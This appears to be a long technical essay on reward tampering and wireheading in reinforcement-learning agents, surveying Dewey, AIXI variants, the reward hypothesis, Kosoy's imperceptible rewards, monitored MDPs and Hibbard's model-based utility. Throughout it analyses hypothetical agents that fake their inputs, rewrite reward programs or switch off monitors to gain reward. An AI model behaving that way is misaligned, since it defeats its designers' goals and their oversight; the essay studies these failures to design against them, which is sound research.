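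The robot could instead hang up a photograph of ten diamonds. There is a 0.10 probability that someone else will put ten diamonds in the room by evening. The camera will show ten whether or not the diamonds are there, so the image is no evidence that they are, and the probability stays at 0.10.

One utility function counts the diamonds in the image, while another is ten times the probability of diamonds given the whole history.

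| | Fetch diamonds | Hang the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the image shows ten | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of ten diamonds, given that image | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Expected score, counting diamonds in the image | 5 | 10 |
| Expected score, using the whole history | 5 | 1 |

The robot that counts diamonds in the camera image hangs a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. The robot that estimates the number of diamonds from its whole history fetches real ones, even if nobody has forbidden photographs, because its estimate accounts for the fact that a photograph changes the image without adding any diamonds.

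The 5 in the bottom row comes from two possible evenings. Half the time the image shows ten diamonds and the history scores 9.5. Otherwise the image shows none, and the history scores 0.5, because the camera may be wrong. The average is 5, which is also the number of diamonds that the robot expects to get by fetching. That is no coincidence, since the laws of probability guarantee that

Σ P(h′ | ha) · E[diamonds | h′] = E[diamonds | ha]

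If U is the expected number of diamonds given the history, the robot can raise its expected score only by doing something it expects to lead to more diamonds, not by arranging for better images.

### Does a function of histories count as a goal about the world?

Taken literally, the definition of a world-directed goal excludes every function of histories. If the stranger's photograph is in place from the start, the robot can have the same history whether the room is full or empty, and any function of histories would then give both cases the same score.

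But this may make no difference to the choice of actions. A robot whose utility function counted the actual diamonds would still have to act on the number it expected, given its history. The robot in the example uses the same number, so the two robots would make the same choices. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent's beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise. A reward function of histories can therefore capture any task that a reward function of beliefs can.

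This equivalence holds only if the probabilities built into U match the ones that the robot uses to predict. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser has a fixed U, while its predictions improve with experience. Suppose the designers allowed for photographs but didn't think of mirrors, and the robot discovers that a few mirrors make one diamond look like ten. It now predicts that setting up the mirrors will leave one diamond in the room. The resulting history would include the movements it made to set them up, but U wasn't written to count those movements as evidence of an illusion. U therefore gives the history 9.5, as if the ten diamonds were real, and the robot sets up the mirrors.

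Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the same problem for a utility function learned from examples. In the example, engineers train a neural network to recognise when a system has built a bridge, and use it to score an agent's observations. The agent has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The engineers can add examples of this trick to the training data and label them as failures, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the agent keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

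Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that a penalty for wireheading would have to be perfect, and proposes a different input. In AIXI's model the world is a program, so a program q together with the agent's actions determines everything that happens. The utility function can score that pair directly, so that the agent maximises

Σ 2^(−length of q) · U(q, actions)

over the programs that fit its history. The full room and the empty room with the photograph are different programs, so U can score them differently even when the robot's inputs are identical. This meets the definition of a goal about the world. Mennen says that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading, and that all U has to do is compute what happens in a program and decide how desirable it is. For the diamond robot, somebody would have to write a function that could find the diamonds in any program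 whatever.

### A history-based reward that prevents tampering

Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function of histories exists that avoids the problem of input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent only for following that policy. The history contains everything the agent has observed and done, so the function can check each action against what the policy would have done. An agent that tampers with its inputs departs from the policy and so gets no reward.

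They illustrate this on a small grid where the agent sees only four squares at a time and can step on a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view. Their function gives a reward only if the agent takes one step up and one to the right and then stops, which brings the diamond to the goal area.

As they point out, this isn't useful in practice, because anyone who could write down the policy could just install it. Designers want a function that recognises a finished task and leaves the agent to find a good way of doing it. Such a function is hard to write if the agent can change how its inputs relate to the task. The condition can also fail when the environment is random or unfamiliar, because a reliable policy will then usually exist only if the observations carry some information about how the task is going.

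The result doesn't contradict Dewey, whose argument is about why an agent does a task. It means that rewards can pick out any task that a deterministic policy can reliably do, but a robot that gets reward only for following the diamond-fetching policy will still fetch diamonds as a means to reward. If it could replace the reward function, it would have a reason to do so, and Everitt and colleagues note that the original function can't penalise the agent after being replaced. They use Dewey's term, observation-utility maximisation, for optimising any reward function of the history. Dewey's agent has a further protection against replacing its function, because it scores any plan to do so with the function it has now.

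The same construction shows that we can infer little about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it is an observation-utility maximiser. Any deterministic policy is optimal for an observation-utility maximiser that assigns a utility of 1 to histories that follow the policy and 0 to all others. This holds even for a policy of only hanging photographs in front of cameras.

### AIXI with other utility functions

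Wyeth and Hutter wanted an ideal agent whose final goal a designer could choose, because AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. In their version, the environment doesn't have to send rewards. The agent considers complete policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility, calculated over AIXI's usual weighted mixture of possible environments.

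Some utility functions don't work, however, because they leave the agent without a best policy. In an example adapted from Wyeth and Hutter, a robot can wait or deliver a diamond at each step. Only the first delivery counts, and a delivery at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Delivering is therefore worth 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.999 at step 1,000. The robot could always get more by delivering one step later, but if it waits forever it gets 0.

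They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. For any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among the histories that share its first n steps must both approach its own utility as n grows. Roughly, what happens far enough into the future must make almost no difference. The delivery example breaks this rule for the history in which the robot waits forever. That history has a utility of 0, but however long the robot has waited, it could still get a utility of almost 1.

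Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but some discontinuous utility functions have one too. For example, suppose utility is 1 if the robot ever delivers a diamond and 0 if it never does. This function is also discontinuous at the history in which the robot waits forever, but the robot can get the maximum utility by delivering a diamond straight away.

Mennen gave an early version of both the example and the condition. He suggested that when the condition fails, the agent should fix a very small number at the start, choose any policy whose expected utility is within that number of the best attainable, and follow that policy forever. This keeps the agent from waiting forever, though it may miss a slightly better policy.

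A general utility function also raises the question of what a history is worth if it ends. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations. The end of the output could mean the agent's death, in which case the designers have to give utilities to finite histories. Or it could mean only that the program makes no prediction about what comes next, in which case a cautious agent might assume the worst.

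Whether the end of a history is treated as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In one example, the agent picks 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but each time it picks 2, there is an even chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always picking 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always picking 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent does better with 1. If the end means ignorance, the worst that could follow is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since no lower reward exists. Always picking 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent does better with 2.

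### When nobody can write the utility function

Rewards have a practical advantage over a fixed utility function. People who can't define a good outcome may still recognise one when they see it and press a button, whereas a fixed U requires the definition in advance. Dewey wanted an agent that could learn what to value without treating reward as its final goal. His value learner starts with a set of candidate utility functions and takes the action that maximises

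Σ P₁(h′ | ha) · [ Σ P₂(U | h′) · U(h′) ]

The outer sum is over possible histories, and the inner sum is over candidate utility functions. P₁ gives the agent's predictions, as before. P₂ gives the probability that a particular U is the right one, given everything in h′. The designers must supply P₂, which means deciding what counts as evidence about the right U, but they don't have to know which U that is.

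*Value learners & wireheading* explains the formula in words. For every possible future history, the agent works out how probable each action would make that history. It scores each history with the mixture of utility functions it would believe in if that history happened. The essay's example is a drone that has to bring you a sandwich and can go to either your home or your workplace.

Suppose the diamond robot is unsure whether its designers want diamonds or rubies and gives each a probability of 0.5. It has time to fetch ten stones, or nine if it first asks which they want. If it fetches ten diamonds without asking, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it asks, and P₂ assigns probability 1 to whatever the designers say they want, it fetches nine stones of the right kind whichever they answer, so the expected utility is 9. The robot asks because the formula applies P₂ to the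 future history, which will include the answer.

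## Does the argument hold when reward is defined on states?

Dewey's argument concerns agents like AIXI, which find the reward among their inputs. The textbook Markov decision process works differently. There the reward is the value of a function R(s, a), where s is the state of the environment and a is the action that the agent takes in it. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

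R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Since R takes states as its input, this objective already ranks states. If R counts the diamonds in the room, a future with three diamonds scores higher than a future with none, and rewriting the counting program doesn't change either score. A defender of reinforcement learning could therefore reply that Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, found a flaw in one way of writing the problem down.

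### The function's value and the number that arrives

The textbook assumes that the value of R is the same as the number the agent receives. But on a real robot, a program computes that number from a camera's images and sends it to the agent through a cable. The camera, program and cable are all part of the environment, so a full description of the state includes their condition. We can therefore define a second function, D, that gives the number the program sends in each state.

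| State of the room and the program | R: diamonds in the room | D: number the program sends |
|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds, program intact | 3 | 3 |
| No diamonds, program intact | 0 | 0 |
| No diamonds, program rewritten to send 10 | 0 | 10 |

D and R are both functions of the state, so a robot that maximises D also fits the textbook definition. Defining reward on states is therefore not enough to give the robot a goal about diamonds.

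With an ordinary learning algorithm, the designer is likely to get D. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and r is the number that has just arrived. The function R appears nowhere in this rule. If the robot ever stumbles on a way to rewrite the program, r is 10, and the estimates rise for every action that leads there. So the reply succeeds only for an agent whose choices depend on the value of R even when a different number arrives.

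### Which goals can a reward function express?

A bolder defence is the reward hypothesis, which holds, in Sutton's wording, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of "a received scalar signal". If that is right, some reward must correspond to the goal of filling a room with diamonds.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined a strict version of the hypothesis. They imagined a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to Bob, an agent that maximises reward. Alice may use only a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step. They proved that there are some tasks she can't convey. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is Bob's position. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up and always down), and no Markov reward function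 makes those four better than all the others.

The reason, according to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), is that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal. Suppose that always going left and always going up both earn the most reward possible, whichever cell Bob starts from. Then left and up are both optimal in every cell, so Bob loses no reward by going left in one cell and up in the next. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

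Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and nearly always found some sets that no reward function could express. They also found tasks that Alice can express with a separate reward function in each of two environments but not with a single reward function for both, so she has to know which environment Bob will work in.

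Alice can express the grid task with a reward function if she adds the direction of Bob's first move to the state. She can then give a reward of 1 for every move in that direction and 0 for any other.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and they require five things of it:

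- **Completeness.** The preference compares any two distributions, though it may rank them equally.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** The order of A and B stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with some third distribution.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
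- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic axioms, which guarantee a utility function u over histories. They already yield a reward of a sort, namely the rise in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the dependence. With all five, and only then, there is a Markov reward r such that

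u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h.

The grid task breaks the fifth axiom. Going left is better than going up if Bob has just entered a cell by moving left, but worse if he entered the same cell by moving up. Multiplying a preference by a factor that is never negative can shrink it but can't reverse it.

Some ordinary goals break the third. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a designer wants as many diamonds as possible, provided the robot breaks no more than half a vase on average. Plan A brings 5 diamonds and breaks nothing. Plan B brings 20 but breaks one vase, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose the robot flips a fair coin to choose between carrying out the plan and staying idle. Plan A then brings 2.5 diamonds on average, while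 plan B brings 10 and breaks half a vase, which is within the limit, so the designer now prefers B.

If each step is a pair of a state and an action, the goal of having diamonds in the room and the goal of receiving high numbers through the cable both satisfy all five axioms. A reward function therefore exists for each, but a designer can't use the theorem to work out which goal a given robot will pursue. Bowling and colleagues allow the preferences to be the designer's, over things that the designer observes and the agent may not. The designer then computes the reward and passes it to the agent, but their proof assumes that the right number reaches the agent. Abel and colleagues likewise mention reward tampering only as a separate problem. Dewey could accept both sets of results, since his objection concerns an agent that can change the number before it arrives.

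### Rewards that the agent does not perceive

An objective can refer to states that the agent can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives an example with a row of five positions and a sensor that sometimes returns "FAIL" instead of the agent's position. The goals in this example concern the real positions, so an agent can achieve a goal without realising it.

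*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) develops a form of reinforcement learning for goals about states of the world. One motivating example is a donor in Dominica who gives money to a malaria charity to save a life in Africa and may never see the result. A function R assigns each hidden state of the environment a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent need not observe. The usual setting is the special case in which each observation includes the reward.

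Kosoy's first example shows how badly this can go. We could adapt it to diamonds by giving a robot a sealed vault with two buttons. One button leaves a diamond inside, and the other leaves the vault empty. The robot thinks each button is equally likely to be the one that leaves the diamond, and it never observes any difference between the outcomes. The reward is 1/2 in the starting state, 1 if the vault has a diamond, and 0 if it is empty.

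The robot's history is a list of the buttons it has pressed. That list is consistent with both wirings, so it doesn't determine the reward. Whatever the robot presses, its expected reward is 1/2 per step, for a total of 5 if γ is 0.9. A robot that knew the wiring would get 1/2 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a total of 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is the first robot's regret, the amount it loses by not knowing its environment from the start. No amount of experience reduces the regret here.

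A designer could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, as in the version of Dewey's agent that scores a history by the expected number of diamonds. Kosoy points out that this leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. But the replacement conceals the regret, because the substitute reward is always 1/2. Even a robot that knew the wiring would score 5, so the ignorant robot would appear to be doing perfectly.

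Kosoy's solution is to let rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. It replaces hidden states with what Kosoy calls instrumental states. (The term has nothing to do with instrumental goals.) An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under every possible course of action. An instrumental reward function is a continuous function of these states that satisfies

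R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p·R(μ) + (1 − p)·R(ν)

for any two states μ and ν and any probability p. The equation is needed because no observation could distinguish a blend of two states from a lottery between them, so the blend has to be worth what the lottery is worth.

Kosoy proved that this amounts to choosing an experiment and a way of scoring its results. The experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and the reward of a state is the average score the agent would get by running the experiment from there. The agent doesn't have to run the experiment each time. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser that uses levers to operate machinery inside a closed box with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows how the metal is shaped but also sets the machinery moving and ruins the work. The agent should therefore open it now and then to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep it shut, even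 though it can't see the paperclips then.

Under this definition, R can score a full room and an empty one behind the stranger's photograph differently, which a function of the history can't do. The two rooms are different instrumental states because the robot would get different observations if it reached behind the photograph.

The robot could still cheat a badly chosen experiment. Suppose the experiment is to look through the camera and count the diamonds. If the robot hangs a photograph of ten diamonds in front of the lens, the room is in a state where that experiment would give ten, so the reward really is ten. Clearing the space in front of the lens first would rule out photographs, but not glass copies. The designer therefore has to think of a test that the robot can't rig, rather than protect a number on a cable.

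### What the regret bound assures

Kosoy's main theorem is that an agent can learn to pursue such a reward in a finite environment where it sees the state but may not know how the state affects the reward. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see every ball's colour, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some.

The theorem bounds the agent's regret, measured per step and averaged over the environments it considers possible. For γ close to 1, the bound is

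C · ∛[(τ + T)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

C is a fixed constant. T is the longest time the experiment takes on average, and τ measures how much worse it can be to start from a bad state than a good one. D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. As γ approaches 1, the expression shrinks to zero. An agent that cares enough about the distant future therefore does nearly as well, on average, as one that knew the environment from the start, even though nobody tells it its reward. It does this by alternating between acting on its current best guesses and running the experiment to improve them.

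The bound doesn't cover environments with traps, mistakes the agent can never recover from. It also doesn't cover hidden states, which Kosoy left for later work. Both problems arise when the agent can be destroyed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that could save someone by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after it is destroyed, all the futures that follow are the same instrumental state, so they must get the same reward whether the person lives or dies. A designer can give them different rewards by letting R depend on facts the agent could never check, but then loses the guarantee of learning.

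That restricts the goals an agent can have about the world. People care about what happens after their deaths, and a robot bodyguard should too. Even with this restriction, Dewey's argument does not apply to the objective of Kosoy's agent, because two futures can bring the same inputs and still differ in reward.

### Rewards behind a monitor

Monitored Markov decision processes, a framework from 2024, address a more practical problem. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

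The framework splits the problem in two. The environment produces a reward rᴱ at every step. A monitor, which has states of its own, determines whether the agent sees that reward or gets the symbol ⊥, meaning that it has seen no reward. The agent may be able to affect the monitor, for instance by pressing a button or moving to a part of the room with sensors. The monitor can also produce a reward of its own, rᴹ, such as a small charge for being watched. The objective is to maximise the expected value of

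Σ γᵗ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ)

and this sum includes every environment reward, seen or unseen. Suppose the diamond robot loses 10 for breaking a vase. If it treated ⊥ as 0, it would have a reason to switch the monitor off before squeezing past the vases. Under the stated objective it loses 10 whether or not anyone is watching.

Dewey's conclusion does not apply to this objective either. But researchers use the objective to judge the agent, and the agent itself still has to infer the unseen rewards from those it has seen. To allow this, Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it may hide a reward but never misreports one. They intend this to exclude awkward cases such as a monitor that always shows 0, but it also excludes the rewritten counting program, which would teach the robot that an empty room is worth 10. The framework therefore explains how an agent can care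 about rewards it does not observe, but it excludes by assumption the kind of interference that worried Dewey.

Even with a truthful monitor, the agent may have to give up reward to find out what is rewarding. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one farther away, but it sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button that lowers its reward. An agent that assumes the best about whatever it hasn't tried expects the two coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one. To learn otherwise, it must first press the button, even though that looks like a bad move.

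Sometimes an agent can't find the best policy however much it explores. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The problem is unsolvable because the two possibilities produce identical experience but call for different choices. Kazemipour and colleagues say that a single reward that can never be seen is enough to make a problem unsolvable. That is slightly too strong by the usual definition, on which a problem is unsolvable if no one policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. If the gold were already worth the highest possible reward, going up would be optimal whatever was on the left, so the problem would be solvable.

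For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen despite trying hard enough, so it takes the gold even if there is treasure on the left. The agent stays optimistic about rewards it might still observe, and a separate routine makes it keep looking long enough to tell the two kinds apart. Their algorithm learned faster than the best earlier method on more than four dozen test problems. They also proved a limit on how much experience it needs, the first such result for monitored problems.

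### Learned reward models and the cactus problem

A less pessimistic approach is to guess the missing rewards from similar cases. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a neural network to predict the environment's reward, using the steps where the agent could see it as training data. A second network then learned to act using the predictions in place of the rewards.

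Their test used a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering bare floor. In the first experiment it could ask to be monitored, losing 0.2 per step. An agent that treated ⊥ as 0 never stopped asking. An agent that ignored the unmonitored steps learned to ask whenever it watered something. The agent with the reward model asked for a while, then stopped, and came close to the best possible score.

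In the second experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot can observe rules out the possibility that watering is harmful on the right. The robot still watered plants properly on both sides. The model's prediction error on unmonitored steps was 1.004 times its error on monitored ones, so it was about as accurate where it had never seen a reward as where it had.

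The robot had not learned what the rewards were in the unmonitored right half of the room. Its network treated plants there like plants on the left, which happened to be correct in this room. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, the robot watered them about as often as the plants, even though the cacti looked different in its input. The error ratio rose to more than two billion, mostly because the error on the monitored side was tiny. Predicting +1 where the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4. Still, the robot was treating cacti like plants, and nothing in its experience would correct this.

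In this case, the objective in the framework also differs from the quantity that drives the machine. The framework scores the robot by the environment's reward, under which watering a cactus is bad, but the robot was trained on the model's prediction, under which it was good.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar things and to differ for new ones. The cautious robot repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved its behaviour according to the one that predicted the lowest reward. In this experiment, it could see the rewards for both plants and cacti in the monitored half, but the other half also contained kinds of plants it had never encountered.

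One new kind of plant had an input code that was the opposite of the code for a cactus. The robot with a single reward model watered it about four times per episode, though this average is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8). That was more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the model treated the new plant as a "super-plant". The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants somewhat more than before. But if the new plant needed water, the cautious robot would let it dry out.

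### What the designer has to supply

For an ordinary learner in a Markov decision process, the designer must write a function that counts diamonds and make sure that the number sent to the agent equals the function's value in every state the agent can bring about, including states where it has gained access to the counting program. The expressivity theorems also require the designer's preferences to be consistent in the ways that Bowling and colleagues list, and the state to record whatever the task depends on, such as the direction of Bob's first move.

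Kosoy's agent doesn't need a reward channel, but its designer must supply an experiment that would reveal how many diamonds there are, and a way of scoring the experiment that doesn't count photographs or glass copies as diamonds. The designer also needs an environment where no mistake is fatal, or some other protection against fatal mistakes.

When the agent sees rewards through a monitor, the designer must ensure that the rewards it shows are correct and cover what matters. Where the monitor shows no reward, the agent has to assume one. If it assumes the worst, it may miss something valuable, such as treasure. If it assumes the reward is like those it has already seen, it may act wrongly where the reward differs, for example by watering cacti as it would other plants.

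## Can an agent value states in a world model that it has to learn?

A reward function on states needs a list of states, but nobody has that list for a robot in an unfamiliar building, so the robot has to learn what the building contains. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model, so that neither a reward nor a camera image has any value in itself.

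### Hibbard's two steps

The agent begins by looking for the best explanation of its history h. Each candidate is a program q, which may involve chance, and the agent picks

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is a prior weight that is larger for shorter programs. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

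The chosen program, q₀, has hidden states. A model of the diamond robot's room might keep track of every diamond, including one that has rolled out of the camera's view. If z is a possible history of these hidden states, the utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

where the sum covers every z. In words, the agent averages the utility of the hidden histories, weighted by how probable each one is given what it has seen and done. It then plans with the same equations as Ring and Orseau's agents.

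Like Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, Hibbard's agent scores histories. But the designers of Dewey's agent had to specify in advance how to interpret the evidence, so a robot that discovered a trick with mirrors could exploit it. Hibbard's agent interprets the evidence using a model that improves with experience, so once it learns what mirrors do, its utility calculation accounts for them.

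No known algorithm finds λ(h) exactly, so a real agent would have to approximate it. The agent also needs time to learn, so Hibbard has it pursue a separate training objective until some step M, then switch to the utility function its designers care about.

### Three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step they change as follows:

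- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.
- r takes the value that s had.
- v takes the value that r had.

The agent observes s and v but never r. Its actions don't affect the three variables, but it can overwrite its two observations with values it chooses, which makes this a simple delusion box. It also makes a guess at each step, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals the environment variable that neither observation shows, and 0 otherwise.

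Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the right model. Except when s takes the opposite value, the two visible variables run through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce such a cycle by themselves. And if the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interference, so its position must depend on something other than the observations. Hibbard tried 1,458 combinations of short rules and starting values by computer, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. But if s happened to flip mostly when the agent guessed "true", the agent might wrongly conclude that its guesses caused the flips.

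In the learned model, the description "the variable that neither observation shows" picks out r. Since r is always what s was one step earlier, an agent that watches s knows r and earns 1 every time. An agent that overwrites its observations can make them look however it likes, but they don't count towards its utility. It has to extrapolate from the last real values it saw, and every flip it misses may throw it off. Its best guess is right with probability

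½ + ½ · 0.98ᴺ

where N is the number of missed chances of a flip that bear on the present value of r, about four in every seven steps. Eight steps after its last real look, the agent is right about 96% of the time. After 71 steps the figure is 72%, and after 351 steps it is 51%, hardly better than the 0.5 that a blind guess earns. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone.

In the second example, the agent's single observation shows an environment variable s, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts s. It can predict s with certainty on three steps in four and has an even chance of being right on the other, so it averages 0.875 per step if it watches s and 0.5 if it blinds itself.

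This result holds because utility depends on whether the description matches s, the cause of the observation. If the description had to match the observation instead, the agent could write its own guess into the observation and earn 1 at every step.

### When looking has no value

Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this only for examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He argues more generally that an agent can increase its utility only by estimating the hidden variables more accurately, which requires it to keep observing. This holds in his examples because they reward the agent for correct guesses, but most goals don't.

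Suppose the diamond robot thinks a locked vault is equally likely to hold ten diamonds or none. Its expected utility is 5. If it looks inside, it is equally likely to find ten diamonds or none, so its expected utility from looking is still 5. Looking helps only if the robot can act on what it sees, for instance by filling an empty vault. If it can't, it is indifferent between looking into the vault and playing itself a video of a full one, and it could choose the video just to save a little battery. So the robot isn't averse to deluding itself. This doesn't affect the number of diamonds, but it would frustrate an owner who wanted the robot to report on them.

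Hibbard himself points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs its observations. If s never flipped in the first example, the agent could track its place in the cycle by counting and still earn 1 at every step with its observations overwritten.

Relying on one best model can also give the agent a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the vault holds ten diamonds according to model A, which has probability 0.6, and none according to model B, which has probability 0.4. The agent picks A, so the utility of its present history is 10. If it uses both models to predict what it would see, it expects that looking inside would lead it to switch to B 40% of the time. Its average utility after looking would be 6, so it prefers not to look. Averaging utility over both models removes this motive, because the expected utility is then 6 whether or not it looks.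 Hibbard suggests that the agent could instead predict with its best model alone. It would then expect looking to confirm A, so it would have no reason to avoid looking, but also no reason to look.

### A state-based goal that rewards delusion

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave Hibbard's argument a simple general form, for an agent that takes one action. Write the state as a pair (x, d), where d is whatever the agent has done to its own reward sensor and x is everything else. If the utility function ignores d, the expected utility of an action a is

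V(a) = Σ B(x | a) · u(x)

where B(x | a) is the probability that the agent gives to x if it takes action a. The proof takes one line: since u doesn't depend on d, the probabilities of the different values of d add up to 1 and drop out. The agent gains nothing by tampering with the sensor. By the same formula it loses nothing either, unless tampering also changes x. (Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs. They think a similar argument covers both.)

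The theorem fails without the condition that utility ignores d. Let u′(x) be the reward that x would earn honestly, and let d turn that reward into the number the agent receives. Now define

u(x, d) = d(u′(x))

Like D, the number the diamond robot's program sends, this is a function of the state. But it is highest when the agent has set its sensor to always report the maximum. The designers need a function that doesn't depend on the sensor, and to write it they have to know which part of the state describes the sensor. That may be very hard if the robot's model is a neural network whose internal states they can't read.

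Everitt and Hutter also consider functions that nearly meet the condition. If no setting of the sensor can change a state's utility by more than a small amount ε, the agent can gain at most ε by tampering. A designer can build such a function by dividing the description of the state into short overlapping stretches, scoring each stretch by the same rule, and adding up the scores. The sensor takes up few of the stretches, so it contributes little to the total. This might suit a designer who wants diamonds and doesn't care where they are, but it assumes that the agent's description is laid out like the world.

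### Describing a goal before the model exists

An agent needs its utility function from the start, before it has learned a model of the world. Hibbard therefore has the designer write a description that the agent later matches to something in its model. In one of his examples, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The description of John Smith might include his name, address and some photographs, and the agent would have to find both him and his health in its model.

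Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work. A description can also fail to match exactly one thing, as it would if his first example had two unseen variables, or none. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps exploring to look for a match. Hibbard concedes that the approach can't work in an arbitrary environment, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what there is to find.

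Everitt and Hutter think the main drawback of giving an agent a utility function on states is that somebody has to write the function in terms of the agent's internal states. Finding what in a learned model a goal refers to is called ontology identification, and they list it as an open problem.

The designer could instead teach the match by example. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers a system that learns a model purely to predict well and separately learns to classify states of that model as meeting the goal or not. Suppose people label some rooms as full of diamonds and others as not. The robot should then reject even a trick that no example covered, because the trick adds no diamonds to the room in the robot's model. If the model changes, the robot relearns the classifier from the same examples.

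But the model also contains the people who labelled the examples. "A room that people labelled as full" fits the examples at least as well as "a room full of diamonds", and it fits better wherever the labellers made a mistake. More labels can't rule out the first description, because each new label is also a fact about what people labelled. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary rooms in worlds where nobody labels anything. But then the system has to describe those worlds, which exist only in its model, in terms that people understand.

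### When the model changes

A goal that matches an agent's world model may stop matching when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, and then its goal is no longer well defined. He called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. AIXI never has one, because it can keep receiving rewards whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc still wanted a goal about the world, for much the same reasons as Dewey.

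His solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. For each new state, a table φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state, and

new utility of a state = Σ φ(old state | new state) · old utility of the old state

A second table translates the other way. A program searches for the two tables that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions about how actions change the state and what the sensors show.

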